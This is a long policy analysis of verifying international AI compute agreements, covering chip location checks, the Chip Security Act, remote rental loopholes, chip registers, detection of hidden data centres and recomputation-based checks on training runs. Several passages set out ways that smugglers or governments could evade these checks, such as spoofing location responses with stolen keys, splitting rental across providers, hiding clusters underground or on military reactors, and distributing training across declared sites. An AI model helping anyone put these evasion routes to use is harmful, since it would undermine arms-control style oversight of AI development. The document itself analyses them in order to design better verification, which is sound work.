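Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key. A smuggler could then leave a small computer in Singapore to answer location checks with the stolen key while the chip ran in Shenzhen. They propose identifying each chip by tiny differences in its hardware, which would be much harder to copy than a key. Their method re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small-scale tests.

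A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. A missed check doesn't show where the chip went or prove that it was smuggled, since it may be broken, in storage or on a network that its owner keeps off the internet for security. An inspectorate would need a rule requiring owners to explain missed checks, and enough staff to follow up.

### What CSET found

The CSET report, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares five ways of locating chips: in-person inspection, inspection by post, inspection by video, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes the timing method. A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspection and the timing method met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some had further faults.

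In the paper's simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than the timing method. A timing check costs little to repeat, whereas an inspector has to travel to every site. Feldgoise says that timing has "serious limitations" and would still send inspectors where the results look suspicious.

CSET expects location checks to give BIS leads by flagging chips outside their expected places, and to force smugglers to spend money on evasion. The extra cost should deter some smuggling, but Feldgoise calls the amount "unknowable". Location checks also cannot stop anybody from using a smuggled chip.

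### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced American chips sent abroad. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia has not confirmed the account.

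The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, but it had a good chance of passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last senator whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement and could choose among several mechanisms, including inspections and location signals. Company attestations would also count, according to Newsroom America. The choice matters because, had the law been in force in 2025, a signed statement from the buyer in the Super Micro case would presumably have been false, like its other papers.

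On 30 November, ahead of any legal requirement, Nvidia said that it would make "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software reports each chip's condition and the network delay to Nvidia, signed with a certificate built into the chip, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026). The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, or about 0.5% of Epoch AI's count. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia has given neither a timetable nor details of how it will check locations during audits. Until it does, outsiders can't judge whether the system would satisfy CSET's four tests.

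### Renting chips from abroad

A Chinese company can use American chips without importing any. It can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet, and location checks will correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the similar example of a server in Singapore, whose user might be an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Megaspeed openly sells computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

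For years, renting chips abroad was mostly legal. BIS restricted it with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, and data centres must find out who owns and controls their customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s running for a year would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

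The limit applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones. A customer could try to rent 700 chips from each of 23 unconnected providers to reach 16,000. Training one model across them would be slow because the chips must constantly exchange data, but the customer could easily use them for inference or many smaller training runs. Only someone who could compare the providers' customer lists would notice.

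Before the rule, Nvidia had told data centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. An operator with 33,000 chips could have met that condition while renting 16,000 of them to one Chinese developer.

Checks on renters only work if the renters can be identified, which banks have long found difficult with shell companies. The customer may be a new firm in Singapore whose owners are hidden behind other firms. C4ADS struggled to work out who owned Megaspeed, a business with billions of dollars in imports, and a small renter would attract much less attention.

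### China's objection

China objects to tracking features in the chips it buys. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with export controls. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any "backdoor" that would let outsiders access or control them.

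The worry is reasonable even if the H20 was harmless. Regular location reports to an American company would help map China's computing centres, and an American law could force the company to hand them over. Foster also plans a bill that would make each advanced chip verify a licence before it connects, which could let a foreign government switch the chip off.

China has objected to the new rental rule too, calling it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". These complaints concern controls that the United States imposed alone, so they don't show that China would reject tracking under an agreement that bound both countries. But China would be very unlikely to accept Nvidia as the inspector, and the United States would be just as unlikely to let a Chinese company query chips in American data centres. The two sides would need timing servers that neither controlled alone, and a way to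 check that a chip's response revealed only its identity and distance.

### What a chip register would need

To start a register of AI chips, designers and manufacturers could report how many they had made, and owners would declare how many they held. Any chips neither declared nor scrapped would be missing. But owners could pass off many missing chips as scrap. If 2% of the world's AI chips broke each year, owners would write off about 400,000 a year, nearly as many as smugglers are thought to have taken to China in two years. Owners would therefore have to hand in broken chips or prove they had destroyed them.

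The inventory would go out of date within days unless every sale, loan and move of a chip were recorded under its serial number. Buyers in the Super Micro case allegedly lied about such transfers, so the inventory should accept a transfer only when both parties confirm it and the chip responds from its new location. Data centres that rent out large numbers of chips would also have to record who rents them.

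Inspectors would then test a random sample of chips on site, at short notice, while the chips are powered on. As with nuclear containers, testing about 300 would expose most frauds that affected one chip in a hundred. The sample needed barely grows with the size of the stock, so checking a site with 100,000 chips need not take much longer than checking one with 10,000.

Chips made in China are the largest gap in the count. American export records don't cover them, and neither Nvidia's software nor the Chip Security Act would apply to them. Even a foreign factory's records may name the wrong customer. CSIS reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips. A complete register would need production figures from Chinese factories and some right to check them, and export controls can't provide either. China's shortage of advanced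 chips limits the problem for now, but the number of uncounted chips will grow each year that outsiders lack this access.

Even a well-run register would start out missing hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips, whose owners would have strong reasons not to declare them. Inspectors would have to find those chips by locating the buildings that house them, or from what the owners reveal when they publish a model.

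## What would reveal an undeclared data centre

A government that wanted to secretly train a model with 10^26 FLOP would need to house about 16,000 H100-class chips for six months. If no register recorded their sale, inspectors couldn't trace the chips and would have to look for the building, which would need electricity and cooling however well its owners hid the paperwork.

At about 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including the rest of the server and the network, the cluster would draw about 22 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI's *xAI QTS Atlanta* gives nearly the same ratio for a real site, estimating that 12,448 chips in a building in Georgia need 17 MW. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that cooling and electrical losses add around 30%, so the cluster's whole building might need 29 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten's rounder figure of one kilowatt a chip gives only 16 MW.

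These differences are small compared with the scale of the largest sites. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in September 2026, has about 946 MW for its computing hardware alone, 43 times as much as the hidden cluster. By November, a site that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle had overtaken it with 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Someone who knows AI data centres only from news photographs of such sites would be looking for something far too large.

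A site of 22 MW uses about as much electricity as 20,000 American homes. Many steelworks, paper mills, chemical plants and ordinary data centres use that much or more. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 MW.

### Satellite photographs

Epoch AI has shown that a small team can learn a lot about data centres from commercial satellite images and public documents. It usually starts with a lead from another source. For example, its researchers learned from a New York Times report that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

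Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the features that, in combination, distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units with large fans stand on the roof or around the walls, backup generators stand in rows beside the building, and a substation connects the site to the grid. The cooling units also give an estimate of the power:

**power for computing = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

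The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building gave almost exactly the same figure.

Most estimates are rougher. Epoch expects 80% of its figures for computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a 22 MW site, that would mean an estimate between about 16 and 31 MW, or between 11,000 and 22,000 chips. The error is much larger if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 GW, which was implausibly high for the building's size.

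Repeated images can also show when a site starts work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia from land clearing in October 2023. By June 2025, the first building was complete, and coloured streaks in the image showed that its fans were turning. In March 2026, water vapour hung over some of that building's towers but not over a second building, where a crane was still at work. Epoch concluded that the second building was not yet running at full capacity. It put the campus at 170 MW by August. The images also helped to distinguish AI buildings from ordinary ones, because one zone lacks the cooling that AI work would need.

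Huawei built the campus openly, with an official ceremony before the land was cleared. Still, the example suggests that a government would struggle to build a very large AI data centre from scratch without other governments noticing. The first Horinger building took about 20 months from land clearing to operation, and analysts with spy satellites would have had all that time to observe it.

### A cluster inside somebody else's building

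The site in Atlanta is a better guide to the hidden cluster because it has about three-quarters as many chips. The developer xAI rents space there in a building shared with other companies. Epoch could not attribute the building's cooling to xAI, and satellite images from August 2025 and the following summer showed no significant change. The chip count came from documents, reported by Business Insider, that xAI had filed with a local development authority to finance the equipment. A government with a secret cluster would file no such documents, and satellite images of its site would look the same as those of Atlanta.

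Some larger clusters also lack the usual signs. Epoch notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter. That may be true for the newest hardware, but somebody hiding 16,000 H100s could choose a building that suits those chips.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the visual clues work best for sites of at least 50–100 MW. Smaller ones may occupy existing buildings or city centres. The clues also vary by country and design. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, and in hot, dry places such as the United Arab Emirates the substation may be too. The small fans of an air-cooled chiller are generally visible only in images sharper than 30 centimetres per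 pixel.

Epoch AI's coverage has improved quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten cited 15%, but by 6 November 2026 Epoch estimated that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 78%. The rest isn't necessarily secret, because Epoch concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will reach roughly 100 MW, though it accepts smaller ones outside the United States. It warns that the many sites below 100 MW are harder to find and could add up to a lot of computing capacity. The hidden cluster would be well below that size.

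Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power because they do not show the number or type of chips. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that no photograph shows the inside of a building, but argues that images are valuable for checking what companies announce. Its study found inconsistencies between the announcements and the activity on the ground at sites in Tennessee and the United Arab Emirates. Both positions can be right, because a photograph is good evidence about a site somebody has already named but much weaker evidence that no other site exists.

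### Heat

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves as heat. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising because this heat is harder to disguise than the building.

In December 2025, the satellite company SatVu released an infrared image of a 700 MW bitcoin mine in Texas, the largest in the United States. The image had a resolution of 3.5 metres, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. SatVu says such images show which parts of a site are active and which substations and cooling systems are under load. If so, an inspector could use them to check whether a supposedly empty hall was running. But SatVu sells the images, and the site it chose uses about 32 times as much power as the hidden cluster.

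An infrared image can narrow the search by showing that a building with no declared purpose gives off 22 MW, but it can't show whether the heat comes from AI chips, mining machines or an ordinary server hall. The choice of site also illustrates this main weakness, because a bitcoin mine gives off the same kind of heat as an AI cluster even though its chips are different and can't train a language model. A factory may be just as warm. Wasil and colleagues also list two ways a determined owner could evade detection, which are to put the cluster underground or pump the heat into a large body of water.

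### Electricity and fuel

A steady 22 MW adds up to about 96 gigawatt-hours over six months. If inspectors had a suspected building's electricity records, they could use its total consumption to calculate the most computation its chips could have performed. Wasil and colleagues suggest getting the records through espionage or measuring activity on the grid with special devices. They caution that such measurements may be precise enough to detect only large violations.

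National electricity totals would not help much. A country whose grid carries an average of 50,000 MW normally loses several per cent of it in wires and transformers. The hidden cluster would account for only 0.04%, so it could go unnoticed, much as a few kilograms of missing plutonium can fall within the measurement error at a reprocessing plant. Records from a single substation are far more revealing. For example, they might show a line supplying 22 MW to a building that the tax authorities list as a furniture warehouse, which would be a good reason to visit it.

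A government can avoid the public grid by placing the cluster inside a power station or by using military reactors. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts. One of these could power the cluster without generating any electricity bills.

Diesel generators would be harder to hide. A generator gets roughly 4 kilowatt-hours from a litre of diesel, so the training run would burn about 24 million litres. At 30,000 litres a load, that would take four or five tanker lorries a day for six months. Neighbours and fuel suppliers could notice the deliveries, and satellite images could show them. Gas turbines on a pipeline would attract less attention, but the gas company would have a record of the customer's name and gas use.

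### Equipment suppliers

The 22 MW cluster would also cost about $840 million, based on the capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power in Epoch's model of an AI data centre. Servers and networks would account for about $570 million, and the building, land, and electrical and cooling equipment for the other $260 million or so.

An agreement could require the makers of large transformers, generators, chillers and network switches to report their sales. Customs officers could look for shipments that exceed the needs of a country's declared sites, and banks could flag the payments, as they already do when they suspect money laundering. Wasil and colleagues expect evaders to respond with shell companies, domestic chips and older hardware.

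Most of this equipment has ordinary uses. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI, so an order for ten chillers is weak evidence of AI work. Liquid-cooling equipment for dense racks of chips would be stronger evidence, but some H100s can run on air cooling. A government could also take over an existing data centre with its transformers and chillers already in place. It would then need only the servers, which in this case it already has.

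### Visits at short notice

An inspector inside the building can see whether the racks contain AI chips, which no outside measurement shows. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest challenge inspections like those for chemical weapons, which a member state can demand when it suspects another of a violation.

Removing the evidence in time would be difficult. At eight chips per server, the cluster has 2,000 servers weighing about 130 kg each, or 260 tonnes of delicate equipment in total. If the owner had only the 12 hours' warning that chemical weapons inspectors can give, lorries would have to leave all night, and anyone watching the gate could probably guess why. Even if the servers were gone, the inspectors would find an empty hall with enough power and cooling for a small town.

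Erasing a data centre's records would take much less time than removing its chips. If inspectors found only the chips, they could prove that the site was undeclared but perhaps not what it had computed. If the owner had replaced the chips with ordinary servers, inspectors might find no trace of the cluster.

The owner could also refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can treat refusal as a violation in itself, or as grounds for presuming a worse one. This gives an honest government a strong reason to admit inspectors, while a dishonest one must choose between exposure and the penalty for refusing. Iran has shown that a government may accept the penalty.

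Governments are unlikely to accept unlimited visits of this kind. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia each 18 inspections a year. With a similar quota, an AI inspectorate would have to choose its targets well.

### One real alarm in 22

Suppose analysts have a list of 1,000 buildings with enough power for the cluster, and one of them houses it. Their test, perhaps combining photographs and infrared images, flags 95% of real clusters and 2% of innocent sites. These numbers are assumptions, and 95% is probably generous for a building this small.

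| | Number of sites | Expected alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden cluster | 1 | 0.95 |
| Innocent sites | 999 | About 20 |

The test will raise about 21 alarms, each with about a one in 22 chance of being real. The test is accurate, but only one of the many buildings checked is an undeclared data centre, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. A government that publicly accused the owner of the first building flagged would almost certainly be wrong.

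The test still helps, because it reduces 1,000 candidates to about 21. Inspectors with 18 visits could check most of those and would find the cluster about four times in five. But if the list had 10,000 buildings, there would be about 200 false alarms, and the inspectors would find the cluster less than one time in ten. The length of the list matters as much as the quality of the test, and the list is longer when the cluster is smaller.

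A second source of evidence can help enormously. Each alarm changes the odds that a site is guilty as follows:

**odds after the alarm = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)**

Here the odds start at 1 to 999, and each alarm multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.02, or 47.5. If other sources are just as accurate and their errors have nothing to do with one another, the figures improve quickly:

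| Sources that all raise an alarm | Chance that the site is guilty | Chance that the real cluster triggers all of them |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.5% | 95% |
| Two | 69% | 90% |
| Three | 99% | 86% |

As the last column shows, requiring more sources to agree raises the chance of missing a real cluster, because any one of them may fail to detect it. It would make sense to send inspectors after two alarms but wait for more evidence before making a public accusation.

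A weaker source of evidence still helps. If electricity records flagged 60% of real clusters and 10% of other sites, a flag would multiply the odds that a site held a real cluster by six. For a site that had already tested positive once, the chance would rise from 4.5% to about 22%.

### Errors with the same cause

Multiplying the sources' false-alarm rates works only if an innocent site that triggers a false alarm in one source is no more likely than any other innocent site to trigger one in the next. This is false for the physical signs of a data centre. A bitcoin mine has fans, gives off heat and uses a lot of electricity, so it could set off the satellite, infrared and grid alarms together. The three alarms would then not be independent evidence.

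If half of the innocent sites that trigger the first test also trigger the second, because they are bitcoin mines or ordinary data centres, about ten innocent sites would trigger both. Only about 8% of the sites that trigger both tests would then be real clusters, compared with 69% if the tests' errors were independent.

The sources can also all miss the same site. An underground data centre powered by a military reactor and cooled by a lake would not show up in the photographs, the infrared images or the grid records. The 95% detection rate applies to clusters whose owners have not prepared for detection, but a government hiding a cluster would design it to evade these methods.

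Reports can also share an origin. Epoch often finds a site in the news first and recognises it in a photograph afterwards. This is a sensible way to search, but it means that the interpretation of the photograph depends partly on the news report. If an intelligence agency names the wrong building, analysts who expect to see an AI cluster there may find its air conditioning suspicious.

The best source for checking a satellite image is one that would be wrong for different reasons. A bitcoin mine can look like an AI data centre from above, but it would not cause a shortfall in a register of AI chips or lead an engineer to report a secret training run. If 16,000 chips are missing from a country's account and a building in that country has 22 MW of unexplained cooling, the two facts together are much stronger evidence than a second photograph. Baker and colleagues describe their six methods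 as largely independent and treat satellite images as a less robust supplement.

Scher and Thiergart similarly recommend monitoring both buildings and chips but relying mainly on chips, because fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones and thousands of buildings could hold them. They think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips if it already had them. Their argument for relying on chips is persuasive for those not yet made, but smugglers have already taken hundreds of thousands, and looking for the buildings that hold these may be the only way left to find them.

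### Better algorithms need fewer chips

The number of chips needed in this example will fall below 16,000 as researchers find ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that training becomes about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, training an equally capable model would take about 5,300 chips after one year and about 590 after three.

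The estimate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times a year, which compounds over three years to give a very wide range of possible cluster sizes. A rate of six times a year is slightly above the yearly range.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed after three years | Power at 1.4 kW a chip |
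|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | About 2,700 | 3.8 MW |
| 3 times | About 590 | 0.8 MW |
| 5.3 times | About 110 | 0.15 MW |
| 6 times | About 74 | 0.1 MW |

Even at the slowest rate, the cluster would be smaller than anything Epoch normally looks for. At three times a year, it would fit in a single large server room, and searchers would have to consider universities, hospitals and office blocks. Satellite searches would then be nearly useless at any image resolution.

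Newer chips shrink the power signature further. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computation per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, new chips in three years could match 16,000 H100s using about 5.5 MW, before any gain from better algorithms. A government that had to rely on old smuggled chips would not get this reduction in power use.

Scher and Thiergart warn that algorithmic progress could speed up if AI systems take over much of the research, since the work consists largely of writing and testing code. An agreement that limited large experiments might slow it down. A secret project might also fall behind if it could not hire the best researchers or if they stopped publishing their work.

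A fixed compute cap would not even prohibit the smaller run. A developer running 590 chips for six months would use about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, far below a limit of 10^26 and also below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the members kept lowering the cap to cover smaller runs, they would soon be monitoring buildings that no one considered AI data centres when they signed the agreement.

However, developers with large clusters benefit from better algorithms too. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued for three years, the largest site would have about 12 times the capacity of today's. By then, the secret cluster would be producing a model that the leading companies had surpassed years before.

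How reassuring this is depends on what the agreement is for. If governments fear that a rival will take the lead, a small cluster that repeats old work is not very worrying. If they fear a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, it doesn't matter that better models exist elsewhere. If the agreement stops everyone else from doing large training runs, lawful developers no longer pull ahead, so a modest secret cluster could take the lead.

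### Training across distant sites

A developer can also divide a training run among several buildings. In ordinary training, each group of chips works through a different portion of the text and calculates an adjustment to the model's weights. The groups then exchange these adjustments and all apply the average before the next step, which keeps their copies of the weights identical.

The chips need very fast connections to exchange data at each step. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, each exchange involves about 2 terabytes, which would take about 160 seconds to send at 100 gigabits a second. If the calculations for one step took ten seconds, the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting.

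The solution is to synchronise less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps, then sends the others the total change in its weights. With one exchange every 500 steps, the chips in this example would work for 5,000 seconds and wait for 160, a loss of about 3%. Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a method called DiLoCo to reduce communication by a factor of 500 and matched ordinary training, although they used only eight groups of chips and small models.

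The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so their average may be worse than a model trained in one place, and the developer may need more computation to compensate. Each site must also have enough memory for the whole model, unless the developer splits the model across sites, which requires more communication. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a trillion-weight model needs 16 terabytes, or at least 200 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Better algorithms may reduce the memory needed by making the model smaller.

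Scher and Thiergart consider splitting a run on 100,000 H100s across 20 sites of 5,000 each. They argue that a state determined to break an agreement could afford this even if it raised the cost by 30%. If splitting the 16,000-chip run likewise required 30% more chips, it would need 20,800, or 1,040 at each of 20 sites. Each site would draw about 1.5 MW, roughly as much as 1,300 American homes.

Leading developers already train across more than one building, but with much better connections than a secret network would have. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model in several data centres and synchronised them at every step over its own network. Scher and Thiergart cite a public estimate that the run used 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 chips, or about 49,000 to 78,000 in total. Distance alone therefore does not prevent a large run, but Google's example doesn't show that a developer could do the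 same over ordinary internet lines.

Public attempts at distributed training started much smaller. In late 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens using machines on three continents. By the usual formula, this took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, around 1,700 times less than a run of 10^26. That was two years ago, by a small company working in the open, so it is a poor guide to what a government could manage now. Scher and Thiergart expect distributed training to work at large scale with losses that a state would accept, but they call their reading of the research cursory.

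Dividing the run also creates more opportunities to discover it. If each of 20 sites had an independent 5% chance of discovery, inspectors would have a 64% chance of finding at least one. The project would need more technicians, leases and deliveries, and anyone who found one site could follow its network connections towards the rest. But the sites would probably share a design, so a method that missed one might miss them all. Inspectors who found a single site with 1,040 chips might also mistake it for a minor breach.

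The prohibited run could also take place in data centres whose owners had properly declared the buildings and chips. The operators of twenty such sites could each devote 1,040 chips to the run and record the work as answering customers' questions. Satellite images would show nothing unusual, and every chip would be in its declared location.

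## How to check what a declared data centre computes

If twenty declared data centres recorded their share of a forbidden training run as serving customers, inspectors would have to compare the records with what the chips had done. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a way to do this for training runs. Later proposals have changed many of the technical details but kept the central idea that the developer must commit to a record and inspectors then recompute a random part of it.

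### Shavit's scheme

The scheme has five steps:

1. At random moments, built-in software pauses an AI chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer stores the copy, and the software records its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single number.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data in order, the settings, and complete copies of the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints. The inspectors receive only hashes of the transcript.
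3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the recorded hashes. For each hash, the developer has to identify the training run it came from.
4. In a cluster that both sides trust, the inspectors pick random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. They load the first, repeat the training that supposedly followed, and see whether they arrive at the second.
5. A program in the same cluster checks the transcript against the agreed rules, for instance by adding up the computation.

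The copies must be made at random times, because a developer who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just beforehand. Each copy contains millions or billions of numbers that depend on all the training up to that point. A different run would almost certainly produce different ones, so a developer would struggle to pass off a forbidden run as a permitted one. The hashes also stop the developer from rewriting a transcript after learning which part the inspectors want to see.

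Inspectors would need to check only a small fraction of chips. Shavit calculates that checking about 6,000 out of 10 million H100s a year would give them a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP within a month of its end. For the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, they would have to check about 12,000 a year, which a dozen inspectors could do if each checked 1,000. A run of 10^25 FLOP uses fewer chips, so catching it would take about 13 times as many inspections.

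The calculation covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a copy made before a run crosses the limit isn't evidence of a violation. It also assumes that every chip has the logging software. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of chips already sold might never be able to run it.

### How many segments to recompute

The training between two checkpoints is a segment. A segment is false if repeating the recorded training doesn't lead to the recorded result. If the inspectors choose segments at random:

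**chance of finding at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − share checked)^(number of false segments)**

If they check 1% of segments and 300 are false, the chance is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

| False segments | Chance of finding one if inspectors check 1% | If they check 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 300 | 95% | Almost 100% |

Checking 1% of a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 10^24 FLOP, which would occupy about 160 H100s for six months. That is affordable, but it mainly catches large-scale cheating. A developer who trained on forbidden data in only ten segments would escape detection nine times out of ten. A limit on total computation is therefore easier to check this way than a ban on certain training data.

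Many segments also require a lot of storage. A checkpoint of a trillion-weight model takes about 16 terabytes, so 30,000 of them would fill 480,000 terabytes. With 1,000 checkpoints the total falls to 16,000 terabytes, but checking 1% of the segments then covers only ten. If 100 of the 1,000 segments were false, inspectors would miss all of them about a third of the time.

The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognise a false segment when they recompute it. Shavit borrowed the method from "proof of learning", which Jia and colleagues devised in 2021 to let developers prove that they owned a model. Other researchers later produced fake transcripts that passed the original check. A government hiding a forbidden run would be even harder to catch, because it would have the true transcript to work from and might spend more on the fake than on the run.

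Shavit suggests making developers start every run from random weights that inspectors can reproduce, and commit to the training data in advance. The second rule doesn't suit reinforcement learning, because the model produces the data during training through its own attempts at a task. Shavit leaves the design of a reliable check as an open problem.

### Getting the same answer twice

Recomputation can also fail to reproduce a result when the developer is honest. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers matters. If a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. An AI chip does a vast number of additions in parallel, and their order can depend on the type of chip, the software, and how many requests the chip is handling together.

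Much of this variation is predictable. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that most inference on Nvidia chips repeats exactly under the same conditions. To reproduce it, a verifier needs to know the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the developer divided the model among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together at each step. Only the number of requests changes during normal operation, and it can be recorded as one whole number per step.

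Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on ordinary processors. It matched all 71 million values that Cankaya compared in one block of a small language model. A verifier could therefore check some of a developer's work without owning any AI chips.

The rounding errors can even serve as evidence of unreported requests, because running these alongside reported requests could change the rounding in the reported answers. In some of Cankaya's tests, however, the number of requests did not affect the rounding once texts were longer than about 4,000 tokens.

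Other experiments show how easily repeated inferences on the same input can fail to match. *EigenAI* (2026) reports a 100% match between two machines with H100 chips, with a 1.8% increase in running time, but no matches between an A100 and an H100. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 4 of 20 repeat runs gave different text because the chip had added numbers in a different order. An inspector who treated every mismatch as cheating would have wrongly accused the developer in those four cases.

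Some software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, which Cankaya found to be the only source of truly random results. Developers can avoid this, and *Vosti* (2026) notes that widely used inference programs such as vLLM and SGLang now have modes designed to give repeatable answers. Cankaya reports that an earlier method of making answers independent of the number of requests slowed inference by about 20%. The Chinese developer DeepSeek claims that its own version causes very little slowdown.

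Inspectors need little computing power if they check only a sample of a model's exchanges. Cankaya calculates that checking 3,200 exchanges gives a 96% chance of catching a developer who misreports one in a thousand. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, and 6,000 tokens per exchange, the check takes 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 could do that much arithmetic in under three hours at 40% utilisation. Imitating the chip on ordinary processors is far slower, and Cankaya expects this to need tens to hundreds of processors running continuously.

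Cankaya tested only inference. Training also requires calculations that run backwards through the model and combine results from many chips. Some standard software for this adds numbers in the order they arrive, which can change how the results are rounded. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) instead accepts small differences when it recomputes fine-tuning, the additional training of an existing model. Longer segments reduced the developer's overhead by requiring fewer hashes, but allowed more rounding error to build up. Accepting larger differences makes false accusations less likely but also makes cheating easier.

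### The later designs at the end of 2026

The field is young but active. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met near a computer security conference to compare methods, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). The main designs are at very different stages:

| Method | What inspectors could learn | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation in a trusted data centre | Whether a sample of the developer's records is true | Good experimental results for inference, much less evidence for large training runs |
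| Secure areas on chips | Which program and model a chip loaded | On sale, but probably too weak to stop a determined government |
| Network recorders | Whether declared work explains the data that leaves the cluster | A detailed design that nobody has yet demonstrated in hardware |
| Limits on connections | Whether a group of chips could take part efficiently in a large training run | Probably possible with small changes to existing equipment |
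| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Whether each chip obeys rules its owner cannot alter | A proposal that needs an agreed design and supervised factories |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Whether an answer came from a particular model, without seeing the weights | Researchers have proved single answers, at great cost for large models |

### Secure areas on chips

Nvidia's Hopper chips (such as the H100) and newer Blackwell chips can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip produces an attestation, which is a fingerprint of the program signed with a secret key. If the program also makes a fingerprint of the model's weights, an inspector can check that the chip loaded an approved model without seeing the model.

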